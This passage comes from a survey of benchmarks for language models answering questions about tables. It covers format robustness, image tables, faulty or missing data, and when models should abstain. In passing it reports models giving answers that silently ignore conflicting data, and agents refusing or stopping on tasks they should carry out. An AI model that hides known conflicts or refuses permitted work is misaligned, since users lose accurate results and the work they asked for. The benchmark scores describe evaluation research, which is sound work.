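Written reasoning can help with every step, since the model can name the cells it needs, plan the operation and calculate in small stages. Results for GPT-3 on TabMWP suggest that calculating in stages helped most on that test. When the two solved examples in the prompt included written solutions, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 63.6% on problems with decimal answers, but only from 58.4% to 60.0% on problems with whole-number answers. The tables were equally small in both cases, so the gains probably differed because decimal answers more often require multiplication or division.

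*Net-Reason* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text such gains require. Its benchmark has 503 questions about tables in technical documents on mobile and computer networks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions and answers, and people checked them. The questions fall into four groups: finding a value, combining several cells, comparing several rows or columns, and interpreting a table with outside knowledge.

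The researchers tested five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each in several versions. Versions trained to reason at length scored 13 to 42 points higher than the base versions, but produced 2 to 15 times as many tokens. Some of this gain must come from other differences in training, because base models aren't trained to follow instructions. Asking a model to think step by step is a cleaner comparison, and it added up to 16 points. A newer, smaller model can also perform about as well as a larger one. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.841 out of 1, and a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.842.

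Models scored lowest on questions that required combining cells or comparing rows, even though they wrote 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text for these questions. The amount of reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

In a second experiment, six models either answered directly or worked as agents that wrote Python, read the output and continued. A more elaborate agent also made a plan and checked its answer. The best agent raised the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.64 to 0.73 and that of Qwen2.5 72B from 0.73 to 0.77. But the score of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.75 to 0.42. The model could evidently read the tables without Python, so it probably had trouble using the tools. The simpler agent used 1.5 to 16 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and the more elaborate one used 4.6 to 40 times as many. The gains were largest for questions about several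 cells and smallest for simple lookups, so using an agent for lookups makes little sense.

Small differences between these scores mean little because GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.51 with those of human experts on a sample of 48. The answer format also had a large effect. Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.599 when it wrote its own answers but 0.983 when it chose from four options, so a multiple-choice version of the test would have made the task look nearly solved.

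Belkhiter and colleagues also tried to save tokens by stopping the reasoning early. Their own method, TRACES, and another called DEER cut the output by 40% to 50% without lowering accuracy. Asking the models to be brief cut it by 20% to 40% but lowered accuracy by up to 13 points.

### When the question doesn't name the calculation

In most of these benchmarks, the question makes it fairly clear what to calculate. An analyst often has to find out what is worth calculating in the first place. Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), in *SLEUTHBENCH*, tested this by hiding statistical patterns in six public datasets on subjects such as house prices and bicycle rentals, each cut to 1,000 rows. They made each question in three steps:

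1. A program changes the table to create a pattern. For example, it might change the number of bicycle rentals so that they peak at a certain temperature and fall on either side of it.
2. A second program checks that the pattern is clearly visible in the changed table. In this case it sorts the rows into five equal groups by temperature and checks that rentals are highest in the group that contains the intended peak.
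3. A third program calculates the reference answer. The model must name the column and give the location of the peak to within 5%.

Because the researchers create the patterns themselves, a model can't find the answer just by remembering the original dataset. The researchers can also produce new questions by running the programs again.

About half of the 140 questions are about faults in the data, such as a label that really means "missing". The others ask how one or two columns affect an outcome. All six models could run Python on the table:

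| Model | All questions | Faults in the data | Effects on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.0% | 85.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7% | 82.9% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.3% | 84.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.7% | 77.6% | 18.8% |

The models were about equally good at finding faults but differed greatly on questions about effects. There were only 64 questions about effects, so each of those scores has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 is too large to be just chance. Python did the arithmetic for every model, so the differences must come mainly from which calculations the models ran and how they interpreted the results.

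Jia and colleagues asked each question in two ways, once in statistical terms and once as a business problem, with the same table and the same correct answer. On questions about effects, the models got 51.0% right with the statistical wording, which often names the pattern to look for, and 32.8% with the business wording. On questions about faults in the data, the overall figures imply that the models did better with the business wording, at about 87% compared with about 81%. Some of the business questions contain more hints. One includes the fact that a yes-or-no column already marks the records for review, while the statistical version only asks which column to use for excluding bad rows.

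The researchers then gave the models a second tool, the Empirical Layer. It contains statistics calculated in advance, including curves that show how each column affects the outcome and which pairs of columns interact. Average accuracy on effects rose from 41.9% to 68.0%, while accuracy on faults hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done best without the tool, gained only 6 points on effects.

Five of the six authors are affiliated with the company Intelligible and were testing a tool they had designed. The test also suits the tool unusually well, because many of the questions are about the kinds of effects that its curves display. The gain shows that models do better when someone has already run the relevant analysis, but it would probably be smaller if other people had written the questions.

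## The same table in a different format

Most benchmarks show a model each table in only one form. In practice, the same figures might arrive as Markdown from a website, as CSV from a database or as a screenshot in an email. A model is robust to format if it keeps giving the right answer when only the presentation of the table changes. Here is the revenue table in JSON:

```
{"0": {"Region": "North", "2024": "120", "2025": "150"},
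 "1": {"Region": "South", "2024": "80", "2025": "72"},
 "2": {"Region": "Total", "2024": "200", "2025": "222"}}
```

And here it is in CSV, with the rows and columns in a different order:

```
2025,Region,2024
72,South,80
222,Total,200
150,North,120
```

Both versions contain the same six figures. The JSON text is longer, but the label "2025" is right beside the 72, so a model doesn't have to count cells to find the year. In the CSV, a model that reads the total from the last row would give North's 150 instead of 222.

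Researchers study four kinds of change:

- **Serialization:** The table changes from Markdown to JSON, for example.
- **Order:** Rows or columns swap places.
- **Header layout:** The regions run across the top and the years down the side, or a header with two levels becomes a single row.
- **Medium:** An image replaces the text.

Reordering a table's rows or converting it to another format tests robustness only if the right answer stays the same. The answer to "Which region comes last in the table?" changes when the rows move, so researchers usually remove such questions. If a spreadsheet marks late payments in red, converting it to plain Markdown deletes that information, and a different answer may be justified.

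### Measuring consistency

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions about tables in each of five formats, and both get 80 right in every format. Model A fails on the same 20 questions every time. Model B fails on a different 20 in each format, so it gets every question wrong exactly once.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Difference between best and worst format | 0 points | 0 points |
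| Questions right in every format | 80% | 0% |
| Questions right in at least one format | 80% | 100% |

Models A and B have the same average and the same spread between formats. Only a question-by-question comparison shows that model B's answers depend on the format. Model B's errors are also easier to fix, because the most common of its five answers would be right for every question. Asking model A again in another format wouldn't fix its errors.

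### Thirty-five versions of each table

*The Mighty ToRR* makes this comparison for ten datasets. Six are FinQA, TabFact, WikiTableQuestions and three parts of TableBench. The other four are QTSumm, in which models summarize Wikipedia tables; SciGen and NumericNLG, in which they describe scientific tables; and a task from TURL, in which they name the type of data in a column. The researchers took 100 examples from each of nine datasets and 79 from the other.

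They wrote every table in seven formats: HTML, CSV, JSON, Markdown, Python code, a list of numbered rows, and a plain string with no line breaks. They did this for the original table and for four altered versions, with reordered rows, reordered columns, rows and columns exchanged (transposed), or added empty rows. This gives 35 versions of each table. The instructions and solved examples in the prompt stayed the same, and the models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

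The robustness score is

1 − average of (best score − worst score),

where the best and worst scores are those a model gets on the same question across all 35 versions. If answers are simply right or wrong, the difference is 1 for any question the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. Model A would therefore have a robustness of 1 and model B a robustness of 0. A model that was always wrong would also have a robustness of 1, so the score means little without the average performance.

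The experiment covered 14 models, all since superseded. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.53 |

Six of the ten datasets use ROUGE, which gives low scores even to good descriptions, so a performance of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the answers were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.92 on WikiTableQuestions and 0.15 on SciGen.

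The robustness scores are also stricter than they appear, because one wrong answer among a question's 35 versions counts as much as 17. A model that answered 98% of versions correctly, with independent errors, would get all 35 right for only 49% of questions (0.98³⁵), giving it a robustness score of about 0.49. Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of formats therefore aren't comparable.

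No format was best overall. For a given model and dataset, scores with the best and worst formats differed by about 0.05 on average, although the gap was 0.20 or more for the three Llama models on TableBench's fact-checking questions. Reordering or transposing tables changed average scores by about 0.03. These models behaved somewhat like model B, in that their average scores hardly moved while many individual answers changed.

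No format is always best, perhaps partly because each suits different questions. According to *TABQAWORLD* (2026), JSON's repeated column names probably help with lookups, but models did worse with JSON on calculations across several rows.

### What averaging does to rankings

Small differences between formats can still change which model comes first. *The Mighty ToRR* ranked the models separately for each version of the tables and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings are identical and 0 if they don't agree at all. For FinQA, W was only 0.35 when each ranking used a single version, but rose to 0.93 when each used the average over 11 versions. For NumericNLG, it rose from 0.29 to 0.54.

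Part of the disagreement between the rankings comes from how close the models' scores were. Three models tied at 0.50, so a change of 0.01 is enough to reorder them. The unstable rankings therefore don't mean that a weak model often beats a strong one.

Using more formats can also make up for having fewer questions. Fifty examples in two formats gave about as stable a ranking as 100 examples in one. This saves work, since a program can convert a table to another format but people usually have to write and check new questions.

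### Moving rows, columns and headers

Earlier studies had found that the order of a table matters. *RobuT* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared answers to 143,477 pairs of original and altered examples, with ten types of change. Some changes moved rows or columns. For others, people replaced headers with synonyms or rephrased questions. Shuffling the rows in WikiTableQuestions lowered the accuracy of TAPEX, an older table model, from 56.9% to 45.7%, and only 71.7% of its correct answers stayed correct. For GPT-3, 90.2% of correct answers stayed correct, but on a sample of only 200 examples. The researchers had noticed that answers in this dataset are often in the first three or last two rows, so a model trained on it may learn to pick answers from those rows.

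In *FREB-TQA*, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024) moved the row that contained the answer and found that accuracy generally fell as the row moved further down. Transposing the tables lowered accuracy on questions with the answer in a single cell by 55 points for TAPEX and 17 points for GPT-3.5. More of GPT-3.5's answers changed than the 17-point drop suggests, with about 22% going from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right.

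The rows and columns of the revenue table can be arranged in 3! × 3! = 36 orders, even with the header row kept at the top. A table with eight rows of data and eight columns has about 1.6 billion possible orders. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a method that searches for the order most likely to make a model fail. They report that the orders it finds substantially lower the accuracy of a wide range of models, including recent ones. These results show that harmful orders exist, but an ordinary table is unlikely to be in the worst one. The effect of a random order is more relevant to someone with an ordinary table, and the researchers say only that random shuffling is "sometimes" enough to cause errors.

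Giving a model extra information about a table's structure doesn't fully solve the problem. *RoTA* (2026) presents a method that gives the model a separate representation of how the cells are related. When the researchers reordered both rows and columns in the text but left this representation unchanged, accuracy still fell from 65.4% to 57.3%.

The ten datasets with 35 versions leave out hierarchical tables, so they don't test complicated headers. *LTEM* (2026) compares six text formats and finds that models begin to have trouble when tables have merged cells and headers with several levels. Ezzakri and colleagues found that HTML worked best for most models on their telecom tables, and they say this is likely because HTML can mark such headers explicitly. Markdown was nearly as accurate and needed 42% fewer tokens.

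### Clean images of the same tables

To find out whether images are harder than text, a researcher has to ask the same questions about the same tables in both forms. Ahsan and colleagues did this for 700 questions from five older datasets. They wrote each table in HTML, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and Markdown, and made a clean image from each version. These are the exact-match accuracies for some of the models, in percent:

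| Model | Text (HTML / LaTeX / Markdown) | Image (HTML / LaTeX / Markdown) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7 / 65.0 / 65.4 | 65.4 / 65.1 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 / 57.3 / 58.0 | 54.6 / 54.5 / 56.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.4 / 51.3 / 53.1 | 46.1 / 45.3 / 45.4 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 47.1 / 47.3 / 44.9 | 48.6 / 48.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 45.3 / 43.6 / 39.7 | 41.1 / 42.1 / 41.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash's six scores are within a point of each other, so neither the format nor the medium affected its average much. Gemma did clearly better with text, while InternVL did slightly better with images. As with models A and B, similar averages don't prove that Gemini got the same questions right each time.

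Some of the apparent effect of format comes from the scoring. Under strict exact match, Qwen3-VL 30B scored 5.6 points higher with HTML text than with Markdown. When longer replies containing the correct answer also counted, it scored 62.9% with HTML and 63.0% with Markdown, so the gap came from how the model worded its answers.

The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Half of the questions are "hard", which means that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash together got at most three of six attempts right when they saw the tables as images. This definition guarantees that these two models score lower on hard questions than on easy ones when the tables are images. Across all the models, true-or-false questions were easier than other types, as expected, since a guess is right half the time. Questions that required a list of items, a count or a calculation were among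 the hardest.

A model can also give different answers for two clean images of the same table. GPT-5.2 gave both the correct number of rows and the correct number of columns for 80.3% of images made from Markdown, but for only 32.9% of those made from HTML. When asked only for the number of columns, it was almost always right in both formats. As with lookups by position, the likely cause is that the model treats the header row inconsistently.

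### Screenshots and photographs

Real images can be blurred, crooked or crowded. Huang and colleagues collected 402 of them from the web, including train timetables, budgets and nutrition labels, and had people write or check 928 questions about them. Of the 21 models they tested, only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 50%. These are its results and those of the next four models, in percent:

| Model | All | Reading cells | Calculating | Checking statements | Hypothetical changes | Colors |
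|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.9 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 75.3 | 55.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.9 | 47.6 | 50.6 | 67.2 | 55.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.4 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 58.2 | 55.1 | 37.5 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 47.8 | 59.3 | 44.9 | 68.7 | 44.9 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 45.8 | 56.7 | 55.1 | 29.2 |

A typical question about a hypothetical change is what the new total would be if every row that went over budget were removed. All five models did worst on color questions, mostly because of tasks that required more than identifying a color. Kimi K2.5 identified a color correctly in 66.7% of cases but counted the cells of a given color correctly in only 27.5%.

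The statement-checking questions are again true-or-false, so a model can get about half right by guessing, which may be why the task looks like one of the easier ones. There seem to be only 67 of these questions, so GPT-5.2's score of 56.7% has a margin of error of 12 points, and the model may have done no better than chance. Some weak models scored below 25%, so they must often have given no usable answer or favored the wrong one.

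Most errors came from finding the wrong part of the table or misreading a cell, not from faulty reasoning afterwards. Accuracy also fell gradually as questions required more cells. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 83.7% of questions that needed one cell and 57.3% of those that needed more than 30. If it had misread each cell independently, it would have answered less than 1% of the latter correctly, so its misreadings evidently tend to occur together.

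There is no text version of the same tables, so these results don't show how much harder a photograph is than text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on the clean images, but those came with different questions. Ezzakri and colleagues compared text and images directly, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 85.6% with HTML and 77.2% with images. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may read images better.

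### Inside the models

Text format has little effect on average scores, possibly because models turn different formats into similar internal representations. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of this by giving open models the same tables in Markdown and HTML. In the early layers, the models spread their attention more widely over the HTML tables, perhaps because the tags add many tokens. In deeper layers, the representations of the two formats became more alike. Accuracy was also similar. When it answered directly, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.2% with Markdown and 61.4% with HTML.

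The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The researchers saw the convergence in t-SNE plots, which reduce thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances. They compared only two formats, mostly in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. The choice of format also sometimes affected accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning, it scored 62.4% with Markdown and 58.4% with HTML.

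The experiment that blocked attention to the table is the study's strongest evidence that models rely on narrowing their attention to the relevant cells. But it hid the whole table from the blocked layers, so it shows only that models need to read the table in those layers, not that they need to narrow their attention. A better test would block only the relevant cells, and then an equal number of irrelevant ones. The study's explanation also fits some models better than others. TAMA, a Llama model trained on table tasks, lost only 6.5 points when the researchers blocked attention to the table in the last quarter of the layers, but Qwen models did badly whichever quarter they blocked.

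The researchers also examined 200 lookup questions. When the 20 cells that got the most attention included the correct one, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.2%. Twenty is a lenient cutoff, since the whole revenue table has only twelve cells. Judging these figures would also require knowing how often the models were right when the correct cell wasn't among the 20.

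### Recent models

Leading models now seem to depend less on the text format. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about a large collection of documents, tested 11 AI agents with tables in HTML and in a form of Markdown that keeps header levels. Seven did better with HTML, but most of the differences were modest. The exceptions include Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did substantially better with Markdown. Someone who uses a particular model may therefore still benefit from testing both formats.

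These are differences in average accuracy, which can be small even when many individual answers change. No one appears to have published the share of questions that the leading models of late 2026 answer correctly in every format. To check an important figure, a user can ask the same question with the table in two formats. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but matching answers may both be wrong, since a model like A makes the same mistakes in every format.

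## Faulty, conflicting and missing data

In many real tables, some figures are missing or wrong. Someone may have forgotten to fill in a cell, pasted a row twice or typed 720 instead of 72. The model then has to work out whether the rest of the table still determines the answer. If so, it should repair the fault and answer; otherwise it should abstain, either by declining to answer or by asking for clarification. Abstention also matters in professional work, and *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of whole workbooks, calls for it.

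### Repair or abstain

Suppose someone asks for South's revenue in 2025, and the revenue table has one of these faults:

| Fault | What the rest of the table shows | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| South's 2025 cell is empty | 222 − 150 = 72 | Answer 72 |
| South's 2025 cell and the 2025 total are both empty | Nothing about South in 2025 | Abstain |
| The same row for South appears twice | Both rows give 72 | Answer 72 |
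| South has two rows, with 72 and 78, and the total is 222 | Only 72 fits the total | Answer 72 and mention the conflict |
| South has two rows, with 72 and 78, and there is no total | Either figure could be right | Abstain, or ask which row is correct |

One way to decide whether a question can be answered from a faulty table is to check whether every plausible correction gives the same answer. This depends on the question as well as the fault. If a table gives South's revenue as 72 in one row and 78 in another, with no total to show which is right, the exact figure is unknown. But both values are below the earlier 80 and below North's revenue, so a model that refused to say whether South's revenue fell or whether North earned more would be too cautious.

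### Gaps, duplicates and longer tables

Wolff and Hulsebos damaged tables from TQA-Bench to see how two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, would cope. In one test they removed a cell that the answer depended on. In another they copied random rows to other places in the same table, and in a third they shuffled the columns. The table shows accuracy before and after each change:

| Change | Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
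|---|---|---|---|
| A needed cell removed | Lookup | 50% → 47% | 29% → 43% |
| A needed cell removed | Sum | 16% → 8% | 13% → 16% |
| A needed cell removed | Average | 17% → 11% | 11% → 19% |
| Duplicate rows added | Sum | 41% → 20% | 30% → 31% |
| Duplicate rows added | Average | 36% → 17% | 36% → 20% |
| Columns shuffled | Sum | 41% → 30% | 30% → 28% |
| Columns shuffled | Average | 36% → 28% | 36% → 32% |

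Duplicate rows hurt performance the most. Only 6% to 27% of the models' answers mentioned them, while 44% to 60% mentioned missing values.

The results for missing values are harder to interpret because the reference answer effectively counts the missing value as 0. That works for a sum of the known figures, but not for an average. If South's 72 were missing, the average regional revenue in 2025 would be 75, half of North's 150, instead of the true 111. Qwen's improvement on lookups may also come from the scoring. Wolff and Hulsebos suggest that the model often declined to answer when the value was missing, and that the LLM judge accepted this as correct.

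The researchers also tested five models on undamaged tables of different lengths. As the tables grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, accuracy on sums fell from 52% to 3% for Llama, from 57% to 2% for Qwen, and from 55% to 15% for GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the five. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on lookups fell much less, from 70% at 2,000 tokens to 64% at 8,000. Sums require reading many more cells than lookups. But something besides length must also have changed, because all five models did worse on lookups at 1,000 tokens than at 2,000.

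All of these models are small and long out of date, and none of them ran code. Even 8,000 tokens is a short input for a current model. The experiment's method is more useful than its percentages.

### Faults with one agreed repair

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested stronger models on five kinds of fault:

- missing values
- placeholders and other obviously bad values, such as 9999
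- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220 beats per minute
- inconsistent formats, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "weight = 22" in another
- contradictions between cells, such as a trip that ends before it starts

Twelve data scientists created 53 tasks by choosing clean public tables and writing questions about them. For each task, experts wrote one program that calculates the answer and others that insert the faults. A fault affects at most 10% of the rows, but always enough to make a naive calculation fail. The program that inserts a fault also produces a repaired table, from which the researchers calculate the reference answer. The researchers varied the size of the tables to make 2,980 test items.

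The main experiment used 313 items with tables of about 8,000 tokens. These are the accuracies of four models that could run Python, in percent:

| Model | Clean | Missing values | Bad values | Outliers | Mixed formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 51 | 55 | 83 | 79 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | 55 | 65 | 74 | 45 |
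| Gemma 3 27B | 76 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 14 |

Each percentage comes from about 50 items, so many have a margin of error of around 13 points, but the drop from the scores on clean tables is far too large to be due to chance. It happened even though the prompt told the models to watch for all five kinds of fault.

With code, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of the questions about clean tables correctly, compared with only 17% without it, but it still failed on most tables with missing values. Gu and colleagues noticed that programs often applied a standard routine, such as dropping every incomplete row, without identifying what was wrong. Dropping a row is right when the missing value can't be recovered, but wrong when other cells determine it, as when a missing body mass index can be calculated from height and weight. In the revenue table, a program that drops South's row because of an empty cell will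 report regional revenue of 150 instead of 222.

The results fit this explanation. Code raised o4-mini's accuracy from 49% to 68% when the correct repair was to drop rows. When the model had to work out or replace a value, its accuracy was 48% without code and 45% with it.

The experiment on table size gave a clearer result than Wolff and Hulsebos's did. Models that answered directly got almost nothing right at 16,000 tokens, while models that used code did about equally well at every size. For the same number of tokens, direct answers were more accurate on wide tables with few rows, probably because the models worked through the rows one at a time.

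A newer study, *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), tested five later models, including GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the same 313 items. Its method adds five calls in which the model inspects the table for faults, along with detailed guidance on how to handle them. This raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points over an ordinary agent with code. For one of the models, Qwen Plus, accuracy was 6.4 points higher with the detailed guidance than with general advice based on the same list of faults. Some of the models still gave wrong answers after they had found every critical row, which shows that finding a fault is a separate skill from knowing how to repair it.

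### Misread characters and shifted columns

Some damage comes from copying a table out of a scan, a PDF or a web page. In this version of the revenue table, the 2025 figures have slipped down a row:

```
| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|--------|------|------|
| North  | 120  |      |
| South  | 80   | 150  |
| Total  | 200  | 72   |
|        |      | 222  |
```

A program that looks up South in 2025 will return 150, but a careful reader will see that the total is smaller than one of its parts and that 222 belongs to no region, and will move the column's values back up.

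*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) introduces 506 damaged items made from WikiTableQuestions, all with their original answers. Some of the damage changes values, for instance by putting an "S" in place of a 5 or swapping decimal points and commas. The rest changes the layout by shifting, merging or splitting rows and columns. An LLM judge and then human annotators kept only damage that changes how a reader must work out the answer, so results on these items overstate the effect of random damage.

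The table shows the accuracy of two models that received each table in Markdown and could run code. The warning was an instruction to look for damage and deal with it.

| Tables | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| Damaged | 65.0% | 78.9% |
| Damaged, with a warning | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Columns shifted up or down | 36.1% | 52.5% |
| Columns shifted up or down, with a warning | 36.1% | 57.4% |

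The warning recovered about half of GPT-5.4's loss and almost two thirds of Claude's. It helped mainly with damaged values and did little for vertical shifts, where the model has to reconsider how the whole table fits together. Claude did better on vertical shifts, at 70.5%, when it got the warning and the table only as an uploaded file, with no Markdown version in the prompt, but there were just 61 such items, so the difference may be due to chance. Dutta and colleagues give no results for undamaged tables with the warning, which might have led the models to "repair" tables that had nothing wrong with them.

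The researchers then trained two very small models to check a table before calculating. One, Gemma 3 4B, improved from 30% to 39% on damaged tables, but from 33% to 56% on undamaged ones. The training apparently improved its general ability to answer questions about tables more than its ability to repair them.

### When the evidence is gone

Every question in these two studies has a correct answer, so they can't show whether a model knows when to decline to answer. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this, as well as whether a model can still find the right answer after the data has been changed. It takes questions about spreadsheets and CSV files from two existing benchmarks and changes the files in 19 ways. Seven of the changes make a question unanswerable, and the other twelve leave the right answer as it was.

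Language models chose, made and checked the changes. Ten human experts then reviewed the results, and an item was kept only if at least 90% of the votes on it were "valid". This left 2,340 items, 1,205 unanswerable and 1,135 answerable. Eight models attempted them with Python and command-line tools.

For unanswerable questions, an LLM judge gives each response 1, 0.5 or 0 points:

- A full refusal earns 1 point. The model declines or asks for clarification, gives the right reason and offers no concrete result.
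- A partial refusal earns 0.5. The model recognizes the problem but still offers a speculative or substitute result.
- Anything else earns 0, including an empty response or a refusal for the wrong reason.

The refusal score equals the share of full refusals plus half the share of partial ones. On one of the two source benchmarks, GPT-5.5 refused fully in 12.99% of cases and partially in 20.46%, which gives a score of 12.99 + 20.46 / 2 = 23.22%.

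Shi and colleagues call this ability "reliability", though the word usually covers much more. By their definition, a model that always abstained at the right time but miscalculated everything else would be perfectly reliable.

For the answerable items, the researchers count how many correct answers a harmless change breaks:

(answers right before the change and wrong after it) / (answers right before the change).

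A model therefore loses nothing here for questions it couldn't answer in the first place. These are the averages over the two source benchmarks:

| Model | Refusal score (higher is better) | Broken answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.21% | 13.23% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.92% | 11.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.58% | 9.10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.16% | 13.17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.10% | 10.56% |
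| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.50% | 36.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.98% | 12.04% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.04% | 16.79% |

Even GPT-5.5, the best model at refusing, gave no valid refusal to about two thirds of the unanswerable questions.

The average refusal score depended on the kind of fault. It was 16.49% when the researchers had deleted evidence, such as a column or a file, and 0.46% when they had added conflicting evidence. The lower score amounts to about 13 points across 2,848 responses, from eight models answering 356 conflict items each.

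One conflict resembles the two rows for South. A ledger of range hoods had one row for a particular hood with a quantity of 43, and the researchers added another with the same barcode range but a quantity of 25. The total is 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row is right. Claude Sonnet 5 counted both rows and reported 1,176, which is wrong either way.

In another case, two columns with different data had the same header, "Total Score", and the software renamed one of them "Total Score.1" when it loaded the table. GPT-5.5 compared the columns and found that they differed in 399 rows, then used the one that had kept its original name. That column put the share of high performers at 58.48%, while the other would have given 69.79%. The model's final answer didn't mention the conflict.

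### Why the best refuser isn't the most robust

To score well on refusal, a model must stop when a calculation is possible but unjustified, while keeping its correct answers requires it to continue when the data look unfamiliar. A model that always calculates a result can therefore do well on altered but answerable tables and badly on unanswerable ones. This may help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks fourth for broken answers but seventh for refusal.

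The two abilities aren't opposites, though. The two smallest Qwen models did badly on both, and the rankings across all eight models have a weak positive correlation of about 0.36. With so few models, that is compatible with no relationship.

The harmless changes also test different skills. Adding rows clearly marked as something other than real observations, such as summaries or test records, was the most damaging change for every model. The "Total" row in the revenue table is one example. Reorganizing the sheets of a workbook was the second most damaging for seven of the eight models. Neither change has much to do with recognizing missing evidence.

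Some of the broken answers may not be due to the changes. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 90% of the time, whatever the table looks like. Of the questions it gets right on the first attempt, it will get 10% wrong on the second, even if the table hasn't changed. That alone could produce a score like Claude Sonnet 5's. The changes do have some effect, because the most severe group of changes broke answers 2.82 times as often as the mildest, which included shuffled rows and columns. But a proper baseline would require asking the original questions twice.

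### Do the low refusal scores hold up?

The paper doesn't print the prompt given to the evaluated models, so it is unclear whether they were told they could refuse. A prompt that demands a number will produce fewer refusals than one that mentions possible gaps in the data. Shi and colleagues report that prompts about such faults "significantly" improved the refusal scores, especially for stronger models, but that the scores remained low. They give no figures for the improvement.

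How to score answers that state their assumptions is also debatable. One item used a workbook that originally had a separate sheet for each month, but the researchers had merged the sheets and removed the month names. GPT-5.5 grouped the employees by the month they were hired, and its answer included a note about this. The paper presents the case as a failure, which is fair because the result answers a different question. But a reader who knows about the substitution can reject the result, whereas a reader would have no reason to doubt Claude's total of 1,176. Even a helpful reply such as "72 or 78, depending on which row is correct" might earn only half a point.

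Scores would stay low even if partial refusals earned a full point. GPT-5.5's score, for example, would rise from 24% to 32%. Errors by the LLM judge are unlikely to explain the low scores either, although the paper reports no comparison with human verdicts and another judge of table answers erred in 16% of cases. If the judge had missed one valid refusal in six, GPT-5.5's true score would still be only 29%. But such errors could easily change the order of the models in the middle of the table. GPT-5.5 may also have had a small advantage because GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same company, helped decide which questions were unanswerable.

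Benchmarks differ on when a model should refuse to answer. Suppose South's 2025 cell is empty, there is no total row, and someone asks for the average regional revenue. Wolff and Hulsebos would count the gap as 0 and expect 75. Under RADAR's rules, the model should drop the row and answer 150. TrustDABench would class the question as unanswerable. It prints a similar case as a failure, in which Gemini averaged the transaction amounts of 20 suppliers because the amount for the 21st was missing. Many analysts would do the same and add a note. The low scores on deleted values therefore partly reflect a strict convention. This doesn't excuse the errors on conflicting data, since no reasonable convention gives a total of 1,176.

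A larger gap is that Shi and colleagues don't separately measure how often models refuse questions they could answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did measure this in *AgentAbstain*, though for AI agents in general rather than for tables. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks, such as booking travel or checking documents. The agent should act in one version of each task and stop in the other, which differs by a single change. The score is pair accuracy, as in SciClaimEval, so an agent that always refuses gets 0%.

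The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. Success on one version of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other, which fits the differing rankings in TrustDABench.

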